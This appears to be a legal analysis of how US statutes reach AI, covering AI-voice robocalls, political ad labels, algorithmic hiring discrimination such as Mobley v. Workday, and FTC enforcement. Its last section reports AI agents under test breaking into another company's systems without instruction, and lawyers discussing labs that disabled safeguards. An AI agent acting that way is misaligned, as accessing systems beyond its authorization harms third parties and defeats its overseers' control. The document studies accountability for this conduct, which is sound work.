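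The justices ruled 6–3 that the Hobbs Act does not stop a trial judge from interpreting the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) independently when one party sues another for violating it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the judge should give the FCC's view "appropriate respect". Justice Kagan argued in dissent that companies would now be able to attack FCC orders long after the deadline, leaving everyone else less certain of the rules.

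The decision can help consumers as well as companies. McLaughlin wanted the judge to ignore the FCC because the agency had read the TCPA narrowly. If a future FCC declared that conversational AI does not use an artificial voice, people who received such calls could likewise ask a trial judge to disagree.

Trial judges have disagreed about whether a text message is a "telephone call". The FCC has treated texts as calls since 2003, but the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules mentions only telephone calls. In July 2025, a federal judge in Illinois ruled in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a telephone call, partly because text messaging was not available when Congress passed the TCPA in 1991. The same month, a federal judge in Oregon ruled the opposite way in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial*. The dispute affects AI that writes texts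 more than AI that speaks, since a phone conversation is clearly a call.

### Would the reading survive without deference?

The FCC issued its AI-voice ruling four months before *Loper Bright*. A judge who owes the ruling no deference would probably still agree with it for a fully synthetic or cloned voice. "Artificial" ordinarily describes something people have made to imitate a natural thing, which is what voice-cloning software produces. Congress wrote "artificial *or* prerecorded", so the first word should cover something besides recordings, and synthetic speech is the obvious candidate. The Illinois judge's point about text messages would not help a caller much, because computers that read text aloud were on sale in the 1980s.

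At least one appeals court had described the term this way before the FCC's ruling. In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that text messages do not use a prerecorded "voice" because a voice has to be audible. The court also described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence", though it did not need that description to decide the case.

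A company whose AI answers questions might argue that it holds a conversation and does not "deliver a message". That argument has some force for home landlines but would be much weaker for cellphones, because the provision covering them does not include the words "to deliver a message".

The TCPA's restriction on autodialers is less suited to current technology. Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that equipment without such a generator does not qualify, even if it automatically texts numbers from a stored list. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) includes a request from Joe Shields to bring one kind of texting system back under the definition.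 A person using that system only has to click "send" to transmit thousands of texts an hour.

Congress defined autodialers by their mechanism, as it had defined machine guns in 1934. Companies could therefore avoid the definition by building different equipment that did much the same job. The term "artificial voice" is much harder to design around because it describes what the person who answers the phone hears.

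The FCC has adapted its arguments to the end of *Chevron*. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft FCC order released in September, proposed to let people withdraw consent to one category of informational robocall without giving up others. The FCC defended the change as "the better reading of the TCPA", whereas under *Chevron* it would have needed only a reasonable reading.

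### The Club for Growth petition

The FCC can also reduce what the TCPA covers without changing its interpretation of the word "artificial". On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to let all noncommercial political callers call cellphones with prerecorded or AI-generated voices without the recipient's consent. The group wanted the change before the midterm elections on November 3.

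Club for Growth called its request a waiver, but the FCC noted that it was also seeking an exemption from the TCPA itself. An agency can waive its own rule, but it needs authority from Congress to lift a statutory requirement. Congress has authorized the FCC to exempt calls to cellphones if the recipient does not pay for them, subject to conditions that protect privacy. The FCC has already exempted some calls about package deliveries and bank fraud.

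The petition proposes the conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). A caller could call a number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out. Club for Growth argued that the current rules "chill important political speech". It also said that AI would help groups reach voters in more languages, and that polls would be more accurate if pollsters could reach more people.

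Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", Swenson reported. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice worried more about AI that talks with voters, because it could make false promises about a candidate or mislead people with incomplete answers. The privacy group EPIC argued that a political robocall to a cellphone disrupts someone's day at least as much as any other unwanted call.

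Club for Growth has a point that it is odd to allow a recorded political message on a landline but not on a cellphone. Its comparison with banks is weaker, because the existing exemption lets a bank send fraud alerts to a number its customer has provided, whereas political groups want to call strangers. The three-call limit also applies separately to each caller, so a voter in a close race could hear from dozens of groups.

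If the FCC granted the exemption, opponents would probably find it harder to challenge than a new interpretation of "artificial", because Congress expressly left exemptions to the agency. They could still argue that the conditions do not protect privacy, and they might also object on free speech grounds. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a TCPA exception for collecting government-backed debts because it favored that speech over political speech. The political consultants in that case had wanted the Court to strike down the whole restriction on robocalls to cellphones, but it struck down only the exception. An exemption only for political calls would also favor speech by subject, this time putting political speech ahead of other speech.

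The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index, and EPIC was publicizing its case for denial on October 30, four days before the midterms. A decision after the midterms could still affect later campaigns.

### Labels for AI in political advertising

In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations, and cable and satellite companies that sell advertising time, to ask political advertisers whether their ads contain AI-generated content. If an ad did, the station or company would have to disclose this on air and in its public file on political advertising. The FCC did not propose to ban such ads or to judge whether they were true, and the requirement would not have covered ads on social media.

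The FCC had a much weaker statutory basis for this proposal than for its robocall ruling. It relied mainly on its general power to regulate broadcasting in the public interest and on laws about identifying sponsors and keeping records of political ads. Those laws help the public learn who paid for an ad, but they do not mention how the advertiser made it. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity (2024) called the plan "deeply concerning" and pointed out that the FCC itself had recognized AI could help small campaigns reach more people.

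In 2002, the FCC lost a similar case over a rule requiring television companies to provide spoken descriptions of on-screen action for blind viewers. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule because it regulated program content and Congress had not authorized it. Congress gave the FCC that authority in 2010. An opponent of AI labels could have cited the 2002 decision, and would also have had a strong free speech argument because the labels concerned political speech. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, voted against the labeling proposal and argued that the FCC lacked authority for it. The proposal stalled after he became chairman in January 2025.

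In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined a request from the advocacy group Public Citizen to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign ads. Instead, the FEC issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral", so it applies to AI as it would to a forged letter.

The FEC's approach is an ordinary application of an old law. It is easier to defend than the FCC's proposal because it does not create a new duty. But the ban is narrow. It bars a federal candidate, or someone working for one, from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent, and it bars anyone from impersonating a candidate or party to raise money. It generally does not cover an independent group that clones a candidate's voice to mislead voters without asking for donations.

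## Which AI harms can civil rights law reach?

Employers, landlords and lenders that use AI to sort applicants must obey the same civil rights statutes that apply when a person does the sorting. These statutes cover particular kinds of decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Whether they also cover the companies that sell the software is less clear.

| Statute | Who must comply | Protected traits | Are unintended effects covered? |
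|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employers with at least 15 workers, employment agencies, unions | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, in the text since 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) | Employers with at least 20 workers, employment agencies, unions | Age, from 40 up | Yes, under a 2005 Supreme Court decision |
| Fair Housing Act of 1968 | Landlords, sellers, mortgage lenders and others in the housing market | The Title VII traits, plus disability and having children | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
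| Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 | Lenders and others who regularly grant credit | The Title VII traits, plus age, marital status and income from public assistance | The Supreme Court has not decided |
| Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (employment provisions) | Employers with at least 15 workers, employment agencies, unions | Disability | Yes, in the text |

Intentional discrimination is the simpler legal theory. In 2022 the EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. An employer that gives software such a rule is discriminating on purpose, which the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 plainly forbids.

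Few hiring tools contain a rule like that. A model trained on a company's past hires may learn to prefer details correlated with being male or white, although nobody wanted it to. Disparate impact covers this case because a claimant can win by showing a practice's unequal effects, without proving intent. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the company's lack of discriminatory intent was no defense. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that résumé-scoring software, like Duke Power's test, raises the question of whether it measures what the job requires.

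### A tool that passes 48 men and 30 women

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 48 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or 0.625. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would need to pass at least 39 women to meet this guideline.

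Four-fifths is only a rule of thumb, and judges also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Courts commonly look for a gap of two or three standard deviations, and here it is about 2.6. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred. With 50 men and 50 women and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.625, but the gap would be only about 1.8 standard deviations. AI tools can create the opposite problem because they screen so many people. If a tool passed 48 percent of 100,000 men and 47 percent of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.98, well above four-fifths, but the gap would exceed four standard deviations.

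A woman who sues under Title VII must show that a "particular employment practice" caused the disparity. She therefore needs to know who passed the screen, not just whom the company hired. If she can show that the parts of the hiring process cannot be analyzed separately, Title VII lets her challenge the process as a whole. That may help when a model is too complex to take apart.

The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For example, the tool might favor people who have worked for five years without a break, when more women than men have taken time off to care for children. Data showing that people without breaks do the job better would be more convincing than evidence only that the tool picks people who resemble past hires, since the company may have hired badly before.

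Even if the employer proves this, the woman can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. She might propose a version of the tool that ignores career breaks and scores a work sample. If it passed 46 men and 42 women, the ratio would rise to 0.91. Vendors can build and compare many versions of a model quickly, so such alternatives are probably easier to find than they were for paper tests. But she doesn't have the vendor's model or data. If she wins, she can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not punitive damages or damages for emotional distress, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination.

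The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission projected a final rule for November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The Guidelines apparently remained in force in early December. Rescinding them would not change the burdens of proof, which Congress wrote into Title VII, but employers would lose the accepted method for proving that a test is job related. The rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines.

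### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that companies using screening tools from Workday, a human resources software company, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections arrived overnight, which he took as a sign that no person had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley does not claim Workday was his prospective employer. He first argued that it was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed that version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, and he then added that Workday was the employers' agent. This theory relies on the employment statutes' definition of an employer, which Congress wrote in the 1960s and which includes an employer's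 agents.

In July 2024 Lin let the case proceed on the agent theory. She reasoned that employers had allegedly let Workday reject some candidates and advance others, which is a traditional part of hiring, and that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut discrimination law. She again rejected the employment agency theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Under her reasoning, a vendor whose program merely applies a filter that the employer chose, such as a required license, would have a much better defense against being treated as an agent.

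On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which is like a class action except that people must opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (JCA, *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*). She thought common evidence could show whether Workday's system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

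Workday then argued that the ADEA allows only employees, not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading. A judge in Lin's own district had rejected it in 2017, but Workday said *Loper Bright* had undermined his decision. Lin ruled against Workday on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She found that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, and that the EEOC's long-standing view that applicants are covered was persuasive under *Skidmore*. The agency's consistent reading thus helped the plaintiffs even without *Chevron*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided the question.

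The parties are now arguing over whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarized Workday's argument that the three disputed features came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only as each customer configures them. The hearing on the collective is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

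Workday's argument rests on a weakness in suing a vendor, which is that Mobley can challenge hundreds of employers' decisions at once only if the software worked in much the same way for all of them. If Lin breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford experts to analyze the software. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

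Housing claimants may not need the agent theory. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "make unavailable or deny" a home because of a protected trait, and that ban is not limited to landlords. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, alleging that its scores ignored housing vouchers and so hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal judge let their housing claim proceed in 2023. SafeRent settled the next year for about $2.3 million and agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated its method.

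### Reasons for a credit denial

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Rejected job applicants usually have no such right. The CFPB, which writes the rules under the act, issued two circulars on how the requirement applies to lenders that use AI.

In the first circular, from May 2022, the bureau rejected the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. In September 2023 it added that lenders may not simply choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. A lender that rejects someone because of their profession, for example, cannot just report "insufficient projected income". In effect, the circulars discourage lenders from using models they cannot explain, although Congress wrote the duty to give reasons in the 1970s for decisions made by people.

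The circulars are policy statements, so the bureau can withdraw them without a rulemaking. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to explain denials is harder to remove because it comes from the statute and from Regulation B, the binding rule that implements it. If a circular were withdrawn, a lender still could not lawfully send vague denials, but the bureau would be less likely to check.

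### The 2025 order against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever they could, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports. The order can change which cases agencies bring, but a president cannot repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit.

The EEOC carried out most of the order. Trump had removed two Democratic commissioners soon after taking office, which left the commission without a quorum for much of 2025. A new Republican majority later adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination, and the commission stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death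 of Disparate Impact*. People whose complaints the commission drops can still sue, but they have to pay for their own investigation.

In June 2026 the Justice Department gave the EEOC a reason to go further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because fear of liability for unequal results will lead employers to make decisions based on race. To prevent this, it interprets Title VII as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer would need only a rational business reason for a selection method, and common methods such as aptitude tests would count as job related from the start.

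This reading would change the result in the hiring example. The employer could defend its preference for unbroken careers by saying that skills get rusty, without providing any data on performance. The woman could still propose the work-sample tool, but she would lose if it cost more or if its effectiveness could reasonably be disputed.

The opinion narrows a statute by reinterpreting it, but judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading, whether that reading narrows a statute or broadens it. They may well find that "business necessity" means more than a rational reason, especially since Congress added those words in 1991 after disagreeing with a Supreme Court decision that had favored employers. The opinion does have some recent support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a ban on discriminatory results in voting law as requiring a strong inference of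 intentional discrimination. The opinion does not address age claims, so it does not directly threaten the collective in *Mobley*.

On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, said it could still subpoena such data in an investigation. But investigators have often used the reports to decide where to look, and signs of biased software might have shown up in them before any applicant suspected it.

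Other agencies could weaken private claims more, depending on whether the ban on disparate impact comes from a statute or only from regulations. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive its funding. Those claims rested on regulations alone, and private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under them since 2001, so little remains once an agency repeals them. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own rule, but tenants can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

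Credit applicants are in a weaker position. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention discriminatory effects, and the best-known statement that it covers them was in Regulation B. In November 2025 the CFPB set out to replace it with a statement that the act does not cover disparate impact. Courts could disagree, but the act protects a lender that follows an official bureau rule in good faith, even if a judge later strikes the rule down. Changing Regulation B can therefore weaken private suits as well as federal ones. States can still use their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest.

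### What these statutes leave out

Applicants usually cannot see the tool that rejected them. Someone uncovered iTutorGroup's age limits by applying twice with different birth dates, but that method works only against a crude rule. A lawsuit may not reveal much about the tool either. On June 1, 2026, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Because of this protection, lawyers advise employers to test under privilege. The practice encourages candid testing, but it also keeps the results from the people best able to use them.

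Consumer reporting laws, though written for other purposes, may help. Job applicants have sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, alleging that it secretly compiled reports on them and ranked their "likelihood of success". If the Act applies, they would have the right to see the reports and dispute errors. The Act would not make a biased but accurate report unlawful.

The civil rights statutes also do not cover some companies and markets. Title VII does not apply to an employer with ten workers. A vendor that is neither an agent nor an employment agency may fall outside the employment statutes even if its product disadvantages people at hundreds of companies. Federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and theaters but not most shops, and it does not forbid sex discrimination. Software that gives worse service to some groups, such as speech recognition that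 misunderstands certain accents, often falls outside these statutes unless it affects a job, a home or a loan.

None of the statutes requires an employer or vendor to test a tool for disparate impact before using or selling it. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test, but a weaker one when applicants cannot detect a problem and federal investigators are not looking for one. The EEOC could not impose a testing duty under Title VII because, as it acknowledges, its power to make binding rules under that statute covers only procedure, records and reporting. New York City needed a new law to require yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

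### Filling the gaps with the FTC's unfairness power

Selbst and Barocas (2023) argue in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC could fill many of these gaps without new legislation. Section 5 covers software vendors as well as their customers, and the FTC can demand a company's records before filing a case, which an applicant cannot do.

They propose that the FTC proceed as it did on data security, by suing individual companies for failing to take reasonable precautions. In the hiring example, the FTC could treat the vendor's failure to test its tool as the unfair practice. Losing a job opportunity is a substantial injury, and applicants cannot avoid a tool they know nothing about. The FTC would still have to show that the harm outweighed the tool's benefits, but a company that could have found and fixed the problem cheaply would have little to argue in response. The FTC used much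 the same reasoning in the Rite Aid case. Upturn, a civil rights group, preferred a general rule in its *Comments on the FTC's proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security*. A rule would give companies clearer notice, but the FTC would need years to complete Section 18's rulemaking procedure.

Critics object that unfairness does not include discrimination. Congress passed separate civil rights statutes, each with its own protected traits, exemptions and defenses, and the FTC could otherwise sidestep those limits. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas accepted a version of this argument against the CFPB, which had told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice under a statute with nearly the same unfairness test as Section 5. He held that this was a major question and that Congress had not clearly given the bureau that power. Selbst and Barocas had anticipated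 both objections.

The FTC would have a better chance in court if it objected to careless testing and used the unequal results as evidence of injury, without claiming that Section 5 bans disparate impact as such. Its case would then be closer to *Wyndham*, where the judges let it apply Section 5 alongside narrower privacy laws. But this approach would cover less than supporters of the FTC's power want, because a company that tested carefully and kept an unequal but profitable tool might escape liability. Section 5 also requires injury to "consumers", and a company could argue that job applicants are not consumers.

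The FTC's current leaders are unlikely to try any of this. The 2025 order applies to their agency too, and they have already canceled the Rytr settlement. A rejected applicant could not bring the case instead, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

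## Can old statutes reach autonomous agents and dangerous capabilities?

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

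Consumer protection and civil rights cases usually concern something a company decided to do, such as advertising a product or screening applicants. In this case, a company's software did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, but no one had chosen to do it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws might still apply, including state negligence and product liability law and the bans on unfair and deceptive practices. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress wrote a clearer law, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

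### Ferguson's comparison with tools

At a Reuters event on September 25, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described an agent as a tool, and said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan, he also objected to describing agents as if they were people, because companies could use that language to escape liability for outcomes they had caused. He did not want new laws yet. He said Congress might consider them once consumer protection and product liability law had proved insufficient, but that it should not listen only to the established AI companies about what to write.

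Ferguson had argued in the Rytr case that a toolmaker is not liable for a customer's deception unless it knows, or has reason to know, what the customer will do. The two positions are compatible when a company tests its own agents, as OpenAI did, because the company is both the maker and the user. They are harder to reconcile when a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's website, because the customer gave the instruction but the developer built the agent. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect such behavior.

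The comparison with tools is imperfect because nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. This matters less under Section 5 than in a criminal case, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to cause harm. It can object to how the company ran its tests even if no employee wanted the break-in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made a similar argument to a House committee on December 2, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. He said that people had designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and that the law could require them to take reasonable care.

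### The FTC investigation

The FTC began investigating the AI companies in the summer of 2026. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson confirmed this, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

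Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to make executives testify. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). The FTC had announced no charges against either company by early December.

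The documents about incidents and safeguards would help the FTC build an unfairness case like its data security cases. Those cases usually involved a careless company that had lost its own customers' data, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another business. Section 5 requires substantial injury to consumers. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but its case would be much stronger if the agents had exposed personal information about the other company's users.

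OpenAI could correctly argue that testing models for dangerous abilities has large benefits. The FTC could reply, as it did about Rite Aid's facial recognition, that OpenAI could have kept those benefits while taking better precautions.

The marketing materials and privacy policies are more useful for a deception case. If a company told customers that it kept its agents under control when its own records showed otherwise, the FTC would not need a new theory of how to test AI. Ferguson may prefer such a case, since he told senators in April 2026 that his agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

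### Enforcing a voluntary promise

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

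No statute requires a company to sign the Accord, but the FTC may be able to hold signatories to it. Since the late 1990s the FTC has treated some broken privacy promises as deceptive, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks the agency can enforce the White House commitments in the same way. If a company tells customers that outside auditors check its safety controls but has not hired any, the FTC can compare the statement with the facts, as it did when DoNotPay advertised a robot lawyer.

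If the company only missed the deadline and had never mentioned the auditors in its advertising, the FTC would also have to show that the promise misled consumers and probably affected what they did. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, but the companies made these commitments at the White House, and someone choosing a chatbot may never have heard of them. A business customer that asked about safety before signing a contract would be a better example of a buyer the promise affected.

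Precision also matters because it is much easier to check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31 than whether it maintained "strong" safeguards. The White House plans to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027, which may give the FTC something more definite to enforce.

If a company settled, the FTC could turn its broken promise into a binding order, with penalties for later violations. But a developer can avoid this risk by promising less, and the Accord's promises don't bind developers that never signed it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the leaders' plan to police themselves and called on Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

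### The intent problem in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. One of its central offenses applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Prosecutors therefore have to prove both the access and the intent.

Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that if "AI agent" were changed to "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, called this a summary of the case for holding the companies accountable. The need to change the words also explains why prosecutors would struggle to bring charges. The agents gained the access, but the law requires intent in a person, and no employee is known to have wanted the agents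 to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not pursue a CFAA charge over these incidents under the current statute. Attributing criminal intent to the model would not help much either, because a model is not a legal person and cannot be convicted.

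Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield its creators from criminal liability, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully. The less a company can predict what its agents will do, the harder it may be to prove that it intended a particular break-in.

Ohm wanted Congress to amend the CFAA so that people harmed by an agent's cyberattack could sue the company that developed or deployed the agent. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm recommended strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries, under which victims need not prove the company was at fault.

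### Could directing or releasing an agent be enough?

Intent is less of a problem when someone directs an agent to break into a computer, because that person chose the access and used software to get it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit touched on this question when it rejected a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges treated a person, not the agent, as the one doing the "accessing", and adds that it can be hard to tell which person that is.

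In *AI Gone Rogue*, Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a company might be liable even if nobody directed the break-in. They cite a CFAA provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. In their view, a company could be reckless if it deliberately turned off safeguards and ran a highly capable model in an environment connected to outside networks.

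The wording of that provision makes this argument harder to sustain, because it requires the access to be intentional and applies recklessness only to causing the damage. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises this objection and concludes that nobody can hack a computer through negligence alone.

The lawyers' two precedents support liability for unintended damage, but neither involved unintended access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had meant the program to enter other people's computers, though he had not meant to cause the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a CFAA claim proceed over a software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche had intended to send the update to its cars.

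A better argument may depend on what the companies have learned since July. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that the first company could say it had not known its models would behave this way, but nobody could say so after several incidents. Those incidents make it much easier to show that a company ignored a known risk. But to prove intent, a prosecutor would probably need evidence that the company was practically certain its agents would enter someone else's computer and went ahead anyway.

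Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison fits civil law better than the CFAA. Courts have long held keepers of dangerous wild animals liable for the harm the animals cause, whether or not the keepers intended it.

President Trump also told the attorney general, in an executive order of June 2, 2026, to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. However, a president cannot remove the intent requirement from a crime that Congress defined. FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September that his agents would concentrate on people who build models in order to commit crimes, ABC News reported.

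A private lawsuit may produce a ruling sooner. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### The Defense Production Act and export controls

President Biden's 2023 order under the Defense Production Act made AI developers report to the government before anything had gone wrong. Section 705 of the act lets the president require businesses to submit reports that the government needs to administer the law. The order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it do something dangerous.

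The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but it never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no court ruled on whether the act supported it.

Commerce would have had a better argument for requiring reports on AI models under the Defense Production Act than the FTC would have for licensing AI training under Section 5. The act expressly mentions reports, and the government can hardly plan for national defense without knowing what industry can produce. Commerce's argument was weaker on the act's purpose, because a judge might have doubted that indefinite reporting on commercial AI models served the same end as the usual one-time surveys of defense suppliers.

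Biden's order required developers to disclose the results of certain tests, but even if that duty had survived in court, the order would not have let Commerce stop them from releasing a model that performed badly. A later president could restore the duty without Congress, and the next one could cancel it again.

Commerce has firmer authority over exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a license to send advanced chips and some technology abroad. In January 2025 it extended this requirement to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls can keep a foreign rival from getting a chip or a model, but they do not give Commerce general power to review models that companies release to Americans. They also generally exclude published technology, so they are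 poorly suited to controlling models that anyone can download.

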